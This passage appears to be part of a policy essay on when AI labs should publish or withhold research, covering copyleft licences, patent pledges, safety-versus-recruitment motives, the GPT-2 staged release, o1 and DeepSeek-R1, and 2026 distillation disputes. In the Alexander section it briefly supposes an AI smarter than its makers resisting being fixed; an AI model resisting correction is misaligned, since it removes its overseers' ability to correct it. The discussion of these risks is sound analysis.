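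A lab considering secrecy has to ask whether its rivals would keep publishing if it stopped. Suppose that in the toy model the lab discovers one doubling and the giant discovers three others. If both publish, everyone improves 16-fold and the giant's lead over the lab stays at 12.9 times. If only the lab withholds, the lead falls to 6.5 times. If both withhold, the giant improves eightfold and the lab twofold, so the lead grows to about 52 times. The small group, which has no discoveries of its own, then ends up 800 times behind the giant instead of 100.

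Google probably was the larger contributor when Karpathy wrote. He put its share of all AI research at about a third. On the same day, in another email from the compilation, Brockman listed ten notable results of recent years to show how well OpenAI was doing. Four were from Google or DeepMind and one was from OpenAI. Brockman wanted the lab to be seen as one that "keeps the other actors honest and open via leading by example". But he also wrote that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers, so its example was already mixed. Google had its own reasons to publish, so it might not have copied a small lab's secrecy any more than its openness. Still, a lab that learns more from others' research than they learn from its own takes a risk when it weakens the custom of sharing.

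### Licences that oblige users to share

If the objection is that rich firms use published work without sharing their own, a lab could publish on condition that they share what they build from it. OpenAI's founders chose not to, since Altman told Levy that people who adapted its work could keep what they made. Copyleft licences, long used by programmers, impose such a condition on software. Anyone may use, change and pass on the program, but whoever passes on a changed version must release its source code on the same terms. The best-known example is the Free Software Foundation's GNU General Public License. Permissive licences let a company keep its improvements to itself.

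Copyleft has worked well for some software, but it would have done little to restrict Google. Copyright covers a program's text, not the idea behind it, so Google's engineers could read OpenAI's paper and write their own code. Karpathy assumed they would. AI is making such rewriting even easier. The open-source advocate Bruce Perens thinks AI will kill software licensing, according to a March 2026 article in *The Register* that *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites.

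The General Public License requires a company to share its source code only if it distributes the program, so Google could improve the code and run it in its own data centres without releasing the changes. A stricter version, the Affero licence, also covers programs that people use over a network. But a chatbot's users interact with the finished model rather than the code that trained it, so Google could still keep the training code private. Google forbids its engineers to use Affero-licensed code. For a lab that wants an equal footing in AI, that ban would be nearly as good as compliance, except that Google could re-implement the ideas in its own code.

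*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains that open-source licences are copyright licences, and that copyright requires a human author. A model's weights come out of an automatic training process, so they probably do not qualify, although no court has settled the matter. The point comes from the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, a copyleft licence has no legal basis for imposing its condition.

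*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports that the open-source community has not agreed whether its standard licences can govern model weights. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) treats it as a violation to build on a model under a strong copyleft licence and release the result under a permissive one, but adds that the law on applying such licences to models remains unsettled.

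Developers can write their own contract instead. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask Meta for separate permission. This is about as close as anyone has come to publishing for everyone except the largest companies, though Meta is one of them and had its rivals in mind. But a contract binds only people who agree to it, and someone who gets the weights from a third party may not have agreed. Most custom model licences also restrict how people may use the models and don't require anyone to share improvements.

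### Patent pledges

A patent, unlike a copyright, can cover a method, and OpenAI could have attached a condition to its promise to share patents. Tesla did this in 2014, when it pledged not to sue anyone who used its electric-car patents in good faith, which excludes companies that bring patent claims against Tesla. A lab could similarly let everyone use its patented training method except companies that refused to share their own improvements. OpenAI's founders announced no such condition, so Google would have been allowed to use the patents without sharing anything in return.

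Even a conditional pledge depends on a strong patent. Teece observes that patents protect new drugs and simple mechanical inventions but are especially weak for processes, and that rivals can often invent around them at modest cost. A method for training a neural network is a process, and a competitor would use it inside a data centre, where the patent's owner is unlikely to see it. American courts also refuse patents on abstract ideas, which makes many algorithms hard to patent. An owner who discovers an infringement still has to pay for a lawsuit, and Teece calls a patent "merely a passport to a journey down the road to enforcement". A small non-profit would have had to take on Google's lawyers, and Google had a large stock of patents to use in a countersuit.

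If a licence or pledge bound Google and Google honoured it, the lab and everyone else would receive Google's improved methods. That would answer premise 4, and it would also have protected the lab in the case where both sides stop publishing. But Google's improvements would tend to suit Google's budget, and no copyleft licence obliges anyone to share chips. If the improved methods worked only above 1,000 chips, a lab with 600 would have a complete description of them but couldn't run them.

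## Safety and recruitment as separate reasons for secrecy and openness

OpenAI's founders cited danger as a reason to withhold results and hiring as one reason to share them. A lab might withhold a paper because it is dangerous or because Google would gain the most from it, and an outsider often can't tell which. But these two reasons for withholding lead to different decisions about what to hide, from whom and for how long.

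### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

The safety argument reached OpenAI's founders through *Should AI Be Open?*, a Slate Star Codex post from December 2015. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, thought that Levy's question about Dr. Evil missed the main danger. If anyone could control a superhuman AI, even Dr. Evil, things would be going better than Alexander expected. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who would test an AI until he was confident it was safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wanted to finish first.

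Dr. Amoral has the advantage because skipping the tests saves years. Dr. Good can win only with a head start, which Alexander had hoped would come from the best researchers recognising the danger and joining the careful side. If Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download the plans, run them on a supercomputer and ignore the tests. Dr. Good then loses the head start, and the most careless person in the world determines how fast AI is developed.

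This argument holds only if AI improves suddenly and is hard to control. Alexander thought a sudden jump plausible because evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands. Once researchers had the basic principles, the rest might be a matter of simulating more neurons. On control, he pointed out that Google Maps still occasionally directed drivers over cliffs after years of use by tens of millions of people. Google can fix those errors, but an AI smarter than its makers might resist being fixed.

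AI has improved quickly since 2015, but over years rather than weeks, and several companies have stayed close in capability. So far, this is evidence against a sudden jump, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people could control an AI far more capable than themselves.

Alexander also considered the risk of monopoly, but thought even Google ruling the world was preferable to probable extinction. Microsoft had once seemed certain to dominate the internet, until Apple and Google outcompeted it, and governments could break up or regulate a company that grew too strong. Because software costs almost nothing to copy, he found it odd to worry that AI would make the rich richer, and thought the likely result was that rich people would get better versions. That argument is more plausible for software like Windows than for today's models, which need chips to produce every answer. Alexander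 was willing to accept concentration for the sake of safety, whereas the equality argument supports secrecy only as a way to reduce concentration.

### The email of 2 January 2016

Two weeks after Alexander's post appeared, someone emailed Musk a link to it, congratulated him on landing a rocket, and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger to the world. Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and Sutskever answered within the hour. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the exchange, with the original sender's name redacted.

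Sutskever restated the post's two assumptions, that AI might take off suddenly and that a safe AI might be harder to build than an unsafe one, and agreed that open-sourcing everything would then help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. As they got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". In the same email, he took the "Open" in OpenAI to mean sharing the fruits of AI and not necessarily the science. He added in brackets that sharing everything was still right in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

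Sutskever didn't mention Google's profits, its market share or OpenAI's chances of catching up, all of which someone making the equality argument would bring up. If Google were at least as careful as OpenAI, his argument would give OpenAI no reason to hide anything from it, however rich Google was.

Musk, at least, did not trust Google to be careful with power. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad news if it won, because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He saw the dangerous developer and the dominant firm as the same company, so the two arguments are easy to confuse in the founders' emails.

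OpenAI defended itself with Sutskever's email in a March 2024 post about Musk. The post's main text quoted the lines about becoming less open but left out the sentence about a sudden takeoff and the remark about recruitment. Without them, Sutskever seems to give OpenAI general permission to keep its science private. In the full email, he gives danger as the reason for becoming less open and recruitment as the reason for staying open until then.

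OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt returned to the email at the trial in 2026. According to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, he also asked whether Musk's company xAI had open-sourced its advanced models, and Musk answered, "No, but it will". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Savitt told the jurors no record showed anyone promising Musk that OpenAI would open-source everything. Savitt may be right about promises to Musk, but Altman had publicly told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. The verdict was based on timing, so it doesn't settle how open OpenAI was obliged to be.

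Brockman came closer to describing the private plan in the answers he drafted for Wired in March 2016, though he didn't mention hiring. He wrote that giving research away was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. He added that the benefits of the research would go to the world in all cases.

### Publishing to attract staff

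The founders had been thinking about hiring since before the launch. Brockman told Musk in November 2015 that the announcement mostly had to appeal to researchers, or at least to those they wanted to hire. Musk wrote in December that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". OpenAI could not match what the big companies paid. In February 2016 it was offering new researchers a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000, while one person it hoped to hire was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock.

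A poorer lab could instead offer researchers the freedom to publish. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom explains that researchers like to publish because it lets them show future employers what they can do. The most talented young researchers have the most to gain, so a lab that wants to hire them has reason to be open even if it doesn't care about science or the public. But Bostrom also notes that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly let their researchers present new work, so openness may have done little more than keep OpenAI from being at a disadvantage in recruiting.

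This complicates the equality argument, because poorer labs lack skilled staff, among other things, and secrecy makes it harder to hire them. If a lab keeps a method secret from Google, the researchers who would have discovered its next method may go to work for Google instead.

Recruitment is also a narrow reason for openness. It favours publishing work that builds a researcher's reputation, and a paper does that much better than a cleaned dataset. It weakens once the lab can pay as well as its competitors, or becomes so successful that people want to join anyway.

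A lab can also release its work to hold competitors back. In an October 2022 email, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model soon, before Stability AI or someone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. The email became public through the trial, and the programmer Simon Willison quotes it in a blog post. Using openness to keep newcomers from catching up is nearly the reverse of what Altman had described to Levy.

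### Bostrom on openness now and later

Alexander treated openness as a gamble on how suddenly AI would improve. Bostrom asked how the effects of openness change as superhuman AI gets closer. He mostly used "openness" to mean releasing code as soon as practicable and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He thanked many people for comments, including DeepMind's three founders.

He thought openness was good in the near term. Any number of people can use the same code or idea, so making it free spreads it at little cost. The effect would be small because so much was already public. Free software might also reduce inequality somewhat if people had the hardware and skill to use it, although technically skilled users might benefit most.

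Over a somewhat longer period, openness could slow progress if firms invested less in research because they couldn't keep the results to themselves. Bostrom took this worry seriously for laws or customs that push every developer to be open. A single lab that opens its work out of altruism would plausibly speed progress, because it leaves most of other firms' incentives to invest in place. But he also cited an economic model in which even such a lab can reduce growth by displacing more commercial research than it adds.

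Bostrom was much more worried about the period near the arrival of superhuman AI. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them are close to the front. If the leader's AI works but would take another six months to make controllable, a leader who is a year ahead can stop and do that work, but one who is only a month ahead would lose first place to somebody less careful. The same applies if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Having more developers near the front also makes it more likely that at least one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

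The same crowding makes it harder for one developer to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom counts this in favour of openness and quotes Musk citing it as a motive for OpenAI. But he is unsure who would gain influence. Once algorithms are public, compute matters relatively more, and wealthier actors tend to have more of it. Openness could therefore make influence over AI more closely match the existing distribution of wealth and power.

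That is close to the premise that dominant firms gain most from a published method. Bostrom drew a different conclusion from it because he thought compute was fairly widely distributed and no company was likely to control most of the world's supply. He thought it more likely that a company or small group would make a critical discovery in secret. He therefore believed openness might benefit the rich as a class while reducing the danger of a single winner.

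He also saw an effect that favours small groups, and illustrated it with a simple model. Suppose that building an AI takes *k* separate ideas, and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. The probability that a group of *n* researchers finds all of them within *y* years is

*P = (1 − e^(−rny))^k*

Suppose *ry* is 0.1 and the AI needs three ideas. If everyone works in secret, a lone researcher has about a 0.09% chance of succeeding, and a group of ten has about a 25% chance. The group has ten times as many people but is about 290 times as likely to succeed. If instead everyone has published and only one idea is missing, the chances are 9.5% and 63%, so the group is less than seven times as likely to succeed.

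Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, and it leaves out compute. Still, it shows why general secrecy suits large labs, which can find every necessary idea themselves. A small lab gains from secrecy only if it can keep reading what the large ones publish. Bostrom couldn't say whether openness would strengthen or weaken those who are already powerful in the world as a whole, because that depends on whether hardware or ideas turn out to be the bottleneck.

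He doubted that many AIs would restrain a bad one, as the founders hoped. Competition among humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once shared the planet. If developers all copied the same published code, their AIs might also share a flaw and fail together.

Bostrom thought it clearly good for labs to share safety techniques, as long as this didn't reveal too much else, and generally good for them to be open about their goals and governance. Outsiders might be particularly useful in safety work, since developers can fool themselves more easily about an AI's safety than about its abilities.

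He also considered the plan Sutskever had set out privately, in which a lab starts open and closes later. If superhuman AI is far off, anything published now will have spread by the time it arrives, so the lab gets the early benefits of openness without making the final race closer. But he wrote that a reversible policy of openness cannot be a credible commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI. People who supported OpenAI because it published its research had no assurance that it would keep publishing once its results became valuable.

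The lab must also judge when to stop being open. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Alexander gave a 25% chance that AI would be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027 and a 75% chance by 2045. A lab this uncertain about timing could justify ending its openness at almost any point.

### Did OpenAI create competitors?

Alexander and Bostrom objected to what OpenAI might publish, while Benjamin Hoffman, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), objected to the lab itself as well. Hoffman argued that DeepMind had been comfortably ahead and could have taken the time to check its work before doing anything dangerous. With OpenAI close behind, each lab had a reason to rush and might distrust the other's haste. By publishing its results, OpenAI also made it easier for more competitors to appear, some of whom might care less about safety.

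Hoffman thought it more likely that neither lab's research had much to do with superintelligence. In that case publishing was good, and Hoffman's complaint was that OpenAI drew money and attention away from long-term safety research. So even one of OpenAI's harshest critics objected to openness only for research that brought superhuman AI closer.

OpenAI did become a close competitor to DeepMind, but Google's own openness about the Transformer helped it to do so.

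Several readers defended OpenAI in the comments on *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* at LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI. One thought the lab had always been more about balancing power than about safety, and compared it to letting anyone grow a dinosaur at home instead of building Jurassic Park safely. Another saw it as protection against Google gaining an unstoppable lead, and against what people do with absurd amounts of power, but doubted it was enough, since OpenAI was subject to American law and based in the same small part of California as much of the industry.

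A third commenter added that developers who work in the open give others less reason to spy on or sabotage them, and show that they aren't secretly trying to impose their values on everyone. Someone replied that giving a technology away makes it the minimum everyone else must have, and could make any country with a computer science department a potential belligerent.

Those who defended OpenAI as a check on Google shared the aim of the equality argument but wanted the lab to publish. Their defence works only if published methods help Google's challengers at least as much as they help Google. Even if they were right, the safety dispute would remain, because Hoffman saw a larger number of capable challengers as the problem.

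### A secret about cryptography

In a case from December 2026, the motive for secrecy was safety and had little to do with equality. Anthropic (2026), the American company that makes the Claude models, announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

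They did disclose that the weaknesses exist and that the remedy is post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. These methods rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Both companies are moving their own systems to them by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. They see no immediate threat to the public, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, also takes the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse is imminent.

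Anthropic had decided differently in July. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), it published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Publishing also lets other people check the work. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. But when an attack works on real systems, the same code would help a criminal.

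This secret is easier to defend than the one Alexander wanted Dr. Good to keep, because the harm is specific, a remedy exists, and the need for secrecy should fade as people replace the weak systems. The weaknesses may not stay secret that long, since two companies found them independently and, as they put it, "American labs are not the only research labs".

However, it does not help create an equal footing. Two rich companies and the US government know about weaknesses in cryptography that people well beyond America rely on, and nearly everyone else has to act on their advice. Most people would probably accept that inequality for a while to avoid giving criminals a working attack.

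### What to hide, from whom and for how long

A lab's reason for secrecy should affect what it does. The comparison should also include commercial advantage, because a company can keep secrets for profit while giving one of the other reasons.

| Reason | What the lab withholds or publishes | Whom it wants to exclude | When the policy should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Withholds methods that mainly help large budgets | Firms that are already ahead | When the lab catches up, or those firms find the method themselves |
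| Fear of uncontrollable AI | Withholds whatever brings such an AI closer, but shares safety techniques | Careless developers, rich or poor | When developers can reliably control such an AI |
| Fear of misuse | Withholds the working attack, but discloses the danger and the remedy | Likely attackers | When defenders have protected themselves |
| Recruitment | Publishes work that builds researchers' reputations | Nobody | When the lab can attract staff without it |
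| Commercial advantage | Withholds whatever earns money | Competitors, rich or poor | When the secret stops paying |

If a method lets a university train a powerful model on ten chips, a lab that wants equality should publish it, because Google already has all the chips it needs. Someone who fears Dr. Amoral should want it hidden, because publishing it would greatly increase the number of people who could build something dangerous. If a method works only on enormous numbers of chips, a lab that wants equality should hide it from Google. A lab concerned with safety might show it to Google, if Google were careful.

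The reasons for secrecy also have different implications for papers and code. In August 2016 Krakovna, who was worried about people running an unsafe AI, suggested sharing papers and data more freely than code, since it was hard to reconstruct a working program from a paper. She made the suggestion in *Clopen AI*, a post for the Future of Life Institute. Karpathy's worry about Google supports the opposite approach, because Google's engineers could easily reimplement a published idea, and keeping the code private would mainly hold back people without such engineers. Now that AI can do much of the work of turning a paper into code, withholding code offers less protection on either view.

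How a lab treats a rich partner can also indicate why it keeps a method secret. A lab that hides a method because the method is dangerous can still share it with a wealthy company that takes good precautions. But if the lab is hiding it to promote equality, it can't share it with that company unless the company is also far behind, because it would be giving the method to the kind of firm it meant to exclude. Sharing the method in return for money or chips fits the commercial motive best, although a lab might accept such a deal because it saw no other way to catch up with Google.

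Outsiders can look for these differences only in what the lab discloses. When OpenAI held back its full GPT-2 text model in 2019, it cited the risk of misuse, so the public could debate the decision. The public has no such chance when a lab stops publishing without saying so, and Krakovna warned that it is hard to verify how much technical information a company is sharing.

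## How long a secret method keeps its advantage

A lab that withholds a method to catch up with Google needs the secret to last. In the three-player example, withholding a method halved the giant's lead over the lab, but only until the giant found or copied it. The lab may become a serious rival if that takes ten years, but if it takes four months, the lab gains very little from depriving everyone else of the method. In 2019 and 2024, OpenAI announced important advances while withholding much of what others needed to reproduce them, and both times others caught up within months.

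### How rivals catch up

Rival labs often discover a secret method themselves. AI researchers read the same papers, buy similar chips and run into the same obstacles, so several groups may be close to the next idea at the same time. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic separately found cryptographic weaknesses.

Staff also take what they know with them when they change jobs. Seven people signed OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that introduced the text model GPT-2. Three of them, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic, and a fourth, Sutskever, started another company. California, where OpenAI is based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still forbids former employees to pass on confidential details, but they remember which approaches failed.

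Sometimes a whole model leaks. In 2022 Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator before releasing the weights, and someone leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). More often, outsiders work from hints in a paper or product, or train their own model on the product's answers.

When a lab announces a result, rivals learn that the result is achievable, even if the lab hides every detail of its method. Suppose a rival can think of ten equally likely ways to make models reason better. Each costs $10 million to test, at most one will work, and success is worth $200 million. If the rival sees a 20% chance before the announcement that one of them will work, each has a 2% chance. The first test then has an expected return of only $4 million, so the rival never starts.

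Then another lab demonstrates a model that reasons better. If the rival is now sure that one of its ten ideas works, it can expect to find it after five or six tests, for about $55 million. If the new product's behaviour narrows the list to three, the expected cost falls to $20 million. The lab could prevent this by hiding the result as well as the method, but then it couldn't release the product.

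### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which it had trained on text from 8 million web pages. The model was a scaled-up version of an earlier one, with more than ten times the parameters and training data. OpenAI published a technical paper and the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

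OpenAI's stated reason was that someone might use the model to write fake news, impersonate people or mass-produce spam and abuse. The company knew that other researchers could reproduce its results, so it did not expect to keep a lasting secret. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

OpenAI then released the model in stages, as *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes in detail. The 355-million-parameter version came out in May and the 774-million-parameter version in August. The full model followed on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement, and The Next Web reported it that day in *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

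By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the one OpenAI was still withholding. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich with no funding, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would release a full-size copy on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He changed his mind after talking to researchers.

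Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish a copy, some time between the August and November releases. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues wrote that neither student had worked on language models before. The students adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from another group, and barely changed its settings. OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned its data, so they collected web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and upvoted, then removed duplicates and very short texts. They tried several times to put questions to OpenAI's researchers but couldn't reach them. Their model still performed about as well as OpenAI's on most of the text-prediction tests.

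They valued the computing time at about $50,000, and Google provided it.

By February 2023 people were downloading the students' replacement dataset about 1.2 million times a month, and Gokaslan said it had become a standard because OpenAI never released its own dataset, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Facebook had used the students' dataset in developing a language model called RoBERTa. OpenAI built a program for detecting GPT-2's writing on RoBERTa, and released it along with the full GPT-2.

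Most of the groups that could copy GPT-2 also kept their copies private. The delay therefore did little to hold back Nvidia, which could train its own model, while people who couldn't had to wait until the autumn. A lab that withheld a model for the sake of equality would want the opposite effect. OpenAI's aim was to prevent misuse, and by November it had seen no strong evidence of any, though it's hard to tell how much the delay had to do with that.

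GPT-2 was hard to keep secret because OpenAI had published a paper on it and training it was cheap. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that "security through obscurity" could no longer work once they had described the model and released the smaller versions. Training has since become much cheaper. In May 2024, Karpathy's code could train the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

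### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

By 2024 OpenAI was withholding more and had a business to protect. On 12 September it introduced o1, a reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, an exam for America's best high-school mathematicians, while its predecessor GPT-4o solved 12%. The preview version released to customers that day scored 45%.

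OpenAI kept o1's weights, data and training details secret. It also hid the model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps in its reasoning, and showed users a summary written by the model. Its reasons included user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of manipulation. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want other models to learn from reasoning it had paid for.

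Yet the announcement also gave competitors a useful hint about which idea to test first. OpenAI attributed the improvement to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a reward when it succeeds. The company said o1 kept getting better with more of this training and with more time to think.

Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, along with its weights and an account of how it was made. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems. The exam is too short for a gap of five points to mean much, so the two models were about level. OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor, o3, in December.

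*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the central method. The model receives a question with a checkable answer and writes 16 attempts at it. A simple program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (A second reward, for putting the answer in the required format, works in the same way.) Each attempt then gets a score that compares it with the rest of its group:

*A = (r − m) / s*

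Here *r* is the attempt's reward, *m* is the group's average reward and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, *m* is 0.25 and *s* is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, and repeats this with new questions. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. An early version, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME this way. It tended to mix English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, and DeepSeek added further training stages to fix such problems.

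DeepSeek had developed this algorithm itself and published it in early 2024, months before anyone outside OpenAI could see o1. It also had its own strong base model. OpenAI's announcement may have encouraged DeepSeek to push the method further, but DeepSeek already had most of what it needed, which is an example of absorptive capacity.

The training that turned the base model into R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said that R1 might have inspired, in some way, almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models. OpenAI's secret therefore gave it little advantage once DeepSeek had published its own method. When several companies know a secret, any one of them can end it by publishing, and a company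 that is behind may want to, because publishing attracts users and makes it harder for the leader to charge high prices.

### The dispute over distillation

Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without permission. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee accusing DeepSeek of distilling American models to train its next one. The Taipei Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg story, reported OpenAI's claim that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used intermediaries to hide their origin, and that the employees had written code to collect answers automatically. OpenAI also complained of networks of unauthorised resellers. It had tried to block such users but had not stopped them.

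DeepSeek has answered the charge about R1 in the current version of *DeepSeek-R1*, which says the company trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. DeepSeek concedes that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its own model may have learned from them indirectly, but it denies including such text on purpose. It also told the scientists who reviewed the paper for Nature that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models.

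Sun found this denial as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer from Hugging Face, could not be completely sure, but told Scientific American that other labs' attempts to repeat the recipe suggested it was good enough without OpenAI's examples. Those attempts are better evidence than either company's word. They suggest that a competitor could have caught up without distillation, though they don't prove that DeepSeek did.

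The accusations spread in 2026. In February, Anthropic alleged that Chinese companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Rowe, 2026, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach, so a single account may not look suspicious. On 8 September several US agencies accused six Chinese companies, and on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot, one of the leading ones, of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

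A month later, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) described reports that both companies had trained on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. If the reports are right, tighter safeguards at one lab may just lead copiers to use another lab's models.

DeepSeek does not appear to have replied publicly to the 2026 charges. China's commerce ministry called the US agencies' allegations groundless, described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly over computing power. The state-run Global Times reported the statement in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since OpenAI charges for something DeepSeek gives away. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies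 Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI.

However common distillation is, it poses a problem for the equality argument, because the more widely a secretive lab offers hosted access to its model, the harder it is to stop a competitor from collecting the model's answers.

### The measured lag

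The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones gives a rough idea of how long a whole collection of secret methods keeps its advantage. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, on which open-weight models have trailed by an average of 8 points, or about four months, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). On 1 September 2026 the gap was 5 points, which would be about two and a half months at the same pace, but it grows again whenever a closed lab releases something new.

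Mozilla made its own estimate from measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models on software tasks. METR records how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to these lengths and found that open-weight models reach a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). When a closed model can do a 12-hour task, the best open-weight model can do one of about seven hours.

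The length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models. If both trends continued, the lag would disappear in less than a year, but Mozilla calls its calculation simplified, and it can't support that forecast. Scott Alexander estimated a slightly longer lag in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He judged that closed models had been about six months ahead for several years and would probably stay there.

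These numbers probably overstate the effect of secrecy, because the leading closed labs also have more chips than their open-weight competitors. Those competitors would need some time to catch up even if they knew all the closed labs' methods. Nobody has measured how much of the four to six months is due to secrecy.

The gap may also be wider in practice than on public tests. Developers themselves ran most of the tests that Mozilla lists. On one test of work in a computer terminal, Moonshot's open-weight K3 scored 88.3 and OpenAI's Sol 88.8. But on a test of professional work that experts grade, Anthropic's Fable 5 led K3 by 92 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means it would win about 63% of direct comparisons. When models had to find several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 41%. According to ASIS International's *Distillation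 AI Systems*, a White House memo of April 2026 warned that distilled models can appear comparable on selected benchmarks. The comparisons also cover only released models, so they miss anything that a closed lab is using internally.

The lag is also weak evidence of how quickly small organisations can catch up. DeepSeek and Moonshot have large teams and plenty of money, so their speed shows how quickly one well-equipped company can follow another. A university group may be able to download their models after four months without being any closer to building one. Alexander gives this as the reason his view has softened. When he objected to OpenAI's openness years ago, he assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had them could become a leading lab. Now he expects people with open weights to be able to use a model but not improve on it.

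### Whether a few months is enough

The lab would need between three and four secret doublings at once to match the giant in the three-player example. If each secret lasts four to six months, the lab has to find a new one every five to seven weeks while the giant finds none. Google would probably also work out a smaller lab's method faster than DeepSeek would, since it has more people and chips.

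So secrecy alone is unlikely to put a poor lab ahead of a rich one. A few months' lead could still matter if the lab used it to gain a more lasting advantage. With the best product on the market for half a year, it might win customers and investors and buy the chips it lacked. But its lead would then depend on money and chips, and it would have become the kind of company it set out to offset.

The same few months may be more useful for safety, in two ways that don't depend on changing who leads. Alexander expects them to give closed labs time to warn everyone about a dangerous capability before open-weight models acquire it. Bostrom's careful leader needed six months to make an AI controllable.

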